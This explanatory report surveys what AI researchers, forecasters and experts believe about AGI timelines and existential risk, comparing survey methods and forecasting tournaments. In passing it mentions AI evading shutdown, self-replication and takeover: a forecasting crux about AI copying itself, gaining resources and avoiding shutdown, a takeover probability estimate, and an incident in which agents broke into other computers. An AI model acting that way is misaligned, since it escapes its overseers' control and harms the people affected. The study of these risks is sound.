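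The events of 2026 are hard to explain as marketing. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in protest. OpenAI paused work on its best models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it could have sold. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence after Alexandr Wang of Meta warned about losing control of AI. A company that only wanted to impress customers would have safer ways to do it. Altman had also written about the danger in 2015, before OpenAI existed or had anything to sell.

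A resignation shows that someone is sincere, but they may still be wrong. Prospect suggests that people in the industry have come to believe their own myth, and the events of 2026 don't refute that version of the criticism. The pauses are weaker evidence than the resignations. OpenAI's followed security failures that would have alarmed customers and regulators even if nobody had mentioned extinction, and Anthropic announced its delay only after its share sale. Commercial interest is therefore a poor explanation for the companies' warnings about AI, though it does explain well why they have slowed down so little.

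## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

Surveys give a better idea of what the tens of thousands of AI researchers think than the views of well-known critics such as Yann LeCun or pessimists such as Geoffrey Hinton. Most researchers expect advanced AI to do more good than harm. About half see at least a 10% chance that it will cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and many hold both views. Their predictions of when human-level AI will arrive are harder to interpret, because small changes in a question can shift the answer by decades.

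### Early polls

In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs considered it negligible, and most of the rest considered it substantial. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 41% of the 123 people who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

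*Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a more careful survey from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. Those who replied were asked when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people chose very remote years from a menu that ran to the year 5000. Both figures exclude the 4% who ticked "never".

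Respondents also estimated the probability of five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, they gave 24% to extremely good, 28% to good on balance, 17% to neutral, 13% to bad on balance and 18% to extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe.

That 18% depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. Of the 170 responses, 115 came from people who had attended conferences that the two men had organised or hosted, on the philosophy of AI and on AGI. These two groups put the chance of existential catastrophe at 18% and 24% respectively. Members of a Greek AI association put it at 6%, and the world's 100 most cited AI authors put it at 8%, though only 29 of them replied. Most people at the AGI conferences did technical work too, so the gap isn't simply one between philosophers and engineers.

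### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by hand. It used two conferences at first, and five conferences and a journal since 2023. The questions have stayed nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the surveys are fairly easy to compare. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026.

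| Round | Responses analysed | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 5% (for "extremely bad" outcomes) |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the dates for the first three rounds, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the 2024 results. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

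The HLMI dates come from an average of all respondents' forecasts, not from the median researcher's answer. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. In the 2024 round, the average curve reached 50% in 2042. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement calls, so another analyst could get a different year from the same answers.

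The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changed by only a year between 2016 and 2022. It moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's launch, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. AI Impacts also surveyed researchers from more publication venues in 2023, but those from the new venues gave similar answers to the others, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

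AI researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Müller and Bostrom had remarked that people tend to predict human-level AI in about 25 years, whenever they are asked. AI researchers no longer fit that pattern, because the wait they expect has shrunk much faster than time has passed. Their 2042 date is close to the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave, but HLMI is a much harder milestone than the one those respondents were asked about.

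### What the 10% means

AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording and reports that the 1,321 people who answered in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

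Ten invented answers show how the median and mean can differ so much:

0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 40, 80

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it is 10. The answers add up to 183, so the mean is 18.3, and 120 of those points come from the two most worried people. If the last person had said 30 instead of 80, the mean would have been 13.3, but the median would still have been 10. The median therefore describes a typical researcher better than the mean, which also depends on how worried the most worried people are. In the real survey, 26% of researchers put the chance at 25% or more.

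Researchers probably became more worried between 2023 and 2024, but not twice as worried, even though the median doubled from 5% to 10%. People prefer round numbers, and few would answer 7% or 8%, so the median can make that jump when a small number of people change their minds. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the question, and 51% in 2024, counting all three versions of the question. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

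Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the 2023 survey, with various wordings of the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines omitted that the question also covered permanent disempowerment. They also made the median sound like an agreed estimate, though the answers ranged widely. Nobody can check these probabilities against past cases.

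### Hopes, worries and the best pace

Most researchers are optimistic about HLMI, but many take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. In 2023, 68% thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

The typical researcher also expects a slower path to superintelligence than many company leaders do. AI Impacts asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance that it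 would be within 30 years.

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. The answers split almost evenly, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9% in a year. A larger share, 72%, wanted more research on AI safety, and this group must include many people who did not want AI to slow down. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster might still want faster progress if they expect large benefits or doubt that a delay would reduce the danger.

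Researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI pursuing its own goals. When asked about the next 30 years, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were that concerned about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian control and about growing inequality. Only 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals.

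### Every task or every job?

In the 2024 survey, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, but full automation of labour didn't reach 50% until 2098, 56 years later. These forecasts contradict each other if respondents read both definitions literally. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Every earlier round had the same contradiction, with gaps of 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

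AI Impacts assigns survey questions at random, and in 2023 it analysed 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence and 774 about full automation. Most respondents saw only one of the two questions, so few had a reason to notice the difference between the forecasts.

AI Impacts says it doesn't know what causes the gap, but the two questions differ in more than their definitions. For the HLMI question, AI Impacts tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the full automation question, it asks about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asks people to think of one of the last jobs that machines would take over. This last step probably matters a lot, because someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate, such as running a nursery school, is likely to give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks"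 in general.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, reports the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation but gives Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which is easier to meet. This makes the gap look more reasonable than it is, because it would not be surprising for full automation to come long after that easier milestone.

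Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of its respondents when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their combined answer was in 17 years. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. The published date combines both sets of answers.

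The surveys therefore don't give a single date for when AI researchers expect AGI. The changes between rounds are more reliable, because AI Impacts has kept its wording nearly the same. Since 2022, the expected date for HLMI has moved 18 years earlier, and the expected date for full automation has moved 66 years earlier.

### How good have the predictions been?

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song. Respondents gave all but six of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. One of the six was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as those on the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar list. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, in 2026. Claude had a person's help, so AI may not have met the survey's milestone exactly, but the researchers clearly underestimated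 how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

Some of the researchers' 2016 forecasts were probably also too early. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about that year, researchers in later rounds gave later dates for 15. The survey team warns that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the economics or politics that will affect what happens.

### Who answers, and who doesn't?

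About 90% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not take part in its survey. If they were less worried than those who did, the results would overstate researchers' fears. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) made this objection to the previous round, which had a 15% response rate. The commenter argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey.

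Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this and other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says a low response rate is normal for a survey of this size, and one analysis of past surveys suggests that about 10% is typical when more than 20,000 people are invited. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and AI Impacts has paid people $50 to take part so that it doesn't hear only from enthusiasts. In 2023, 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction.

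Her best evidence comes from respondents who told AI Impacts they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the full sample. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because AI risk frightened them. Only about 10% of all respondents described the subject as a particular interest.

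This defends the 5% median from 2023 well, but the 10% median from 2024 is less robust. Only 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a chance of 10% or more, so if about two dozen of them had given a lower figure, the median would have fallen below 10%. A small difference between the people who replied and those who didn't could have the same effect.

The results would look very different if the survey mainly attracted people who were already alarmed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on people who chose to attend a Harvard talk on the subject. Before the talk, their mean answer to a very similar question was 50.5%, about three times the mean in the 2023 survey of researchers.

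Other biases affect the results in different ways. In 2023, women were about a third less likely to respond than the average invitee, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their underrepresentation alone would make the results more alarming.

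AI Impacts' links to people who worry about AI risk are another possible source of bias, and critics have suggested that the survey might favour its funders' views. Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, so the group has little reason to please its funders. Unconscious bias could still affect which questions the group chooses, but it publishes their exact wording and reports the results that make them look unreliable, including the gap between HLMI and full automation.

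The survey probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, as its authors acknowledge, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws from. These researchers see new models months before anyone else and seem to expect faster change. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth.

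Including more company staff would therefore probably make the survey's forecast dates earlier, but it might not make them more accurate, because people who work at a company are more likely to believe in its goal and may own its shares. Published interviews with insiders are no substitute for a survey. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on one interview series, notes that the makers of the series found people through their own contacts and ended up with a disproportionate number from safety teams.

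The answers in the 2024 round were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The respondents had not seen agents that could work alone for hours, the attack on Hugging Face or the proofs of autumn 2026. If the pattern since 2022 has continued, researchers would give earlier dates today. It is harder to guess how their views of the danger have changed, because the two years since have brought both more alarming incidents and more impressive benefits.

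### Concerns, experts and the public

University College London ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024, with 4,260 respondents, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). In reply to an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio reports. The AI Impacts survey measured something different, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A researcher can be more concerned about another risk and still accept that there is a small chance of an existential catastrophe.

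The 3% is useful evidence that extinction isn't what most AI researchers think about first, but it is little evidence of how likely they consider it. The survey also had a response rate of only 4% and seems to have excluded about a fifth of the completed responses, according to Grace, who is comparing it with her own survey.

The Pew Research Center compared the views of about 1,000 AI experts with those of more than 5,000 American adults in a 2025 report. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, versus 17% of the public. The experts know more about what AI can do, but they are also more likely to have well-paid jobs because of it. Their technical knowledge also isn't enough to predict whether AI will replace workers in other jobs, such as call-centre staff.

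### A panel on 24 kinds of risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a broader group of 272 experts about the near future. They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The study had three rounds in late 2025. The panel came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

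The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years. If organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, they put the chance above 10% for 18 of the 24. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists the figures for the five leading risks:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons | 21.5% |
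| People using AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 21% |
| Concentration of power | 18% |
| A race between AI developers or states | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

With practical safeguards, the experts still gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%.

These numbers look far more alarming than those from AI Impacts because they cover only five years. But a catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These thresholds are hardly equivalent, since Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, and an AI-assisted cyberattack could do so without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match across kinds of harm, and that small changes to them could move a risk above or below 10%.

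The risks also can't simply be added together, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both of the first two rows of the table. A 5% chance for each of the 24 risks would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, even with the safeguards, but only if the risks were independent. The study is therefore better at ranking risks than at measuring the total danger. It suggests that experts worry most about misuse, powerful systems and concentrated power, though there was no consensus even on these. Only 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, and no other risk got more votes.

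### Can today's methods reach AGI?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report published in March 2025. It found that 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This fits LeCun's view better than the companies'. But each respondent's answer depended on whether they counted additions such as reinforcement learning and tools as scaling up.

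The news site Cybernews asked a similar question in a small online poll of 103 published researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Yet 22.3% said AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Such a system is much easier to achieve than HLMI.

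Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. More people said that AGI existed than said that current methods were enough to build it, so at least three respondents said the first but not the second. With only 103 respondents, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points for the evenly split questions, even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random.

The poll is still interesting because it took place after the summer's attack and GPT-6 Astra's release. About 30% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half (48.5%) expected AI's long-term effect to be very or fairly good, and 29.1% expected it to be somewhat or extremely negative.

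In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% preferred a slower pace. Opinion may have shifted towards caution since then, but the Cybernews poll is too small, and its question too different, to show by how much.

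## Why do informed people disagree so widely about the risk?

AI researchers give very different answers to the same question about extinction. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of estimates in AI Impacts' 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%. A survey can't explain such a wide spread because respondents don't have to defend their answers.

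The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, has run two studies in which people who disagreed about the risk debated each other for weeks or months. Few changed their minds, but the second study helped show where they disagreed. The two sides differed little on whether very capable AI is coming, but much more on how quickly the world would change afterwards and how far to trust an untested argument.

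### Four months of persuasion

The Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and asked them about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of similar people, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning. They could earn money by persuading others.

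The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes together, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives those for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts in the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
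| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how likely disasters are in general.

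Four months of discussion didn't close the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. But the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts much either, so they could also have been looking for confirmation.

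Some participants pointed to practical problems with the tournament. In comments on the Institute's announcement, one said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another doubted that anyone could settle such complex matters in comment threads. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament was therefore a poor test of whether better arguments would have changed people's minds.

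### Eight weeks of closer argument

The Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people. It chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. Each person had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

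The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

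Misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap, because each group could list the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, while one concerned participant replied that many things would have to go right for people to survive. (Carlsmith and Soares had the same dispute over Carlsmith's premises.)

Despite their different headline figures, the groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The typical sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the typical concerned participant 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

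This 405-year gap is the most revealing result in the study. Sceptics generally assumed the world changes slowly, and some thought people would still be needed for many less common tasks. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics considered a poor way to forecast.

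### Which events would change their minds?

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, nearly all about events before 2030. For the most promising ones, everyone estimated how likely the event was and how high the long-run risk would be if it happened. The table shows the median answers for five of them.

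| Event by 2030 | Chance, according to concerned group | Chance, according to sceptics | Concerned group's estimate of catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics' estimate of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
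| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |

The METR question was one of the best at bringing the groups together. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that, for the typical pair, learning the answer would on average shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. A finding of dangerous abilities would make the sceptics ten times as worried, but they hardly expected one. The concerned group already expected AI to gain such abilities eventually, so they would learn little from the finding.

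No single question could have been expected to change the sceptics' estimates much more. A person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, because that alone would make today's estimate higher than 0.1%.

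AI has since solved difficult mathematical problems, years before the 2030 deadline. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but their own forecasts implied that it would barely change their views of the danger. The concerned group would be slightly less worried than if it hadn't happened. Faster economic growth before 2030 wouldn't have changed the view of the typical member of either group.

The attack on Hugging Face is more directly relevant to the disagreement, since sceptics had said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. It is also partly relevant to the METR question, but breaking into other computers isn't the same as surviving an attempt to switch the agents off.

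Each group also said it would learn a lot if people it trusted changed their minds, but the two groups trusted different people. If alignment researchers changed their minds, the concerned group would lower its estimate to 6%, while the sceptics would barely change theirs. Relying on trusted colleagues in this way may be sensible, because a change in their views suggests that new evidence has appeared, but it also makes it easy for the two groups to keep disagreeing.

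Personality may also explain some of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, so they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that concerned people are more open to new experiences. Nobody in the study took a personality test, and neither trait would show which side is right.

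### Different starting points

People can also read the same evidence correctly and stay far apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried person puts it at 25%. They then see a result that both consider ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, says:

new odds = old odds × 10

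The same evidence multiplies both people's odds of danger by ten. The sceptic's estimate rises from 0.1% to about 1%, while the worried person's rises from 25% to 77%, so the gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 76. To bring the sceptic to 50%, the evidence would have to be about a thousand times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

People's initial estimates of the risk depend on which past cases they consider relevant. Someone who considers that no new technology has ever wiped out humanity will start near zero, while someone who considers what happened to less intelligent species will start much higher. Both comparisons are weak. No earlier technology could make its own plans, and mammoths and chimpanzees could not influence how humans developed, whereas people can influence how AI is built.

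Trust in people's ability to correct mistakes also matters. Many sceptics expected testing, restrictions and better alignment methods to catch problems in time, while concerned participants thought competition would make companies careless. The sceptics were not relying only on new laws. They gave a 10% chance that the government would require testing before deployment by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 80%. On a separate question about AI regulation, however, the sceptics gave higher odds than the concerned group (50% against 36%).

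### Different questions

Informed people disagree partly because they have different outcomes in mind. The 2023 study counted only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. It would not have counted a comfortable life under permanent AI control, but AI Impacts' surveys would.

The distinction between takeover and extinction can change an estimate a great deal. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks only about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction. Combining these figures gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in that period, so the same person could answer 35% or 9% depending on which outcome they were asked about.

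The groups' estimates are closer over a longer time span. Concerned participants gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years, and sceptics gave 30%. But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the concerned group gave a 32% chance and the sceptics 1%.

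The format in which people give their estimates may affect those estimates even more than the outcome they are asked about. When the Institute surveyed the public, people who answered with odds such as "1 in 10,000" gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered with percentages. An Institute employee expected the effect to be smaller for the tournament's participants, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

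A single percentage also doesn't show how much a person knows. Two people might both say 10%, one after years of study and the other because it sounded cautious. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't, questions these two people would answer differently.

Differences in values seem to explain less of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* sorts disputes about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, and the Institute's two groups disagreed mainly about facts and causes. Several sceptics said even their own estimates were uncomfortably high, and one thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity warranted the same response.

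### Does knowing more make people worry more?

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% of all the respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that power helps with almost any goal.

Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them. A survey taken at one time can't show which is true. The sceptics in the Institute's study read the main arguments and questioned specialists, but their estimate of the risk stayed at about 0.1%, which is evidence that knowledge alone isn't enough to make people worry. However, the Institute picked them because they were unconvinced, so their response doesn't show how a typical researcher would react.

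Nate Soares's Harvard talk offers some evidence that arguments can change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject gave a higher probability afterwards, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower probability and none gave a higher one. Before the talk, people who knew more were no more worried than the rest. Newcomers may simply be easier to sway, especially straight after hearing a persuasive speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

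Selection affects the tournament too. About 42% of its experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 study and helped choose the participants who were concerned about AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within two years, a period over which a forecast of little change is often right.

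Asking AI systems doesn't solve the problem. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably learned from published surveys and similar text, so a person who asks a chatbot may get the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist.

### What can forecasting records show?

A good record would normally be a reason to trust one group over the other, but extinction forecasts can't be scored in any useful way. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to score them. If people survive to 2100, the expert who said 3% will have given that outcome a 97% chance, and the superforecaster who said 0.38% will have given it 99.6%. Because both considered survival almost certain, that one result can't show whose estimate was better.

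Shorter-range forecasts can at least test whether a group understands AI progress. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had expected in 2035 and experts in 2030.

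The experts did better on AI, but they were also too optimistic about green technology. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore come from expecting all technology to advance quickly. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change.

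People who answered these questions accurately were also neither more nor less worried about the long-run risks than those who answered them badly. This is weak evidence, because many of the questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events, and skill at forecasting those may have little to do with skill at forecasting a sudden change.

The missed forecasts should still make superforecasters less confident about how fast AI will progress. If powerful AI arrives decades earlier than they expected, there will be more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. But the Olympiad result is not evidence about whether AI systems will have dangerous goals or whether people could stop them, so sceptics could accept much faster progress without changing their views on either question.
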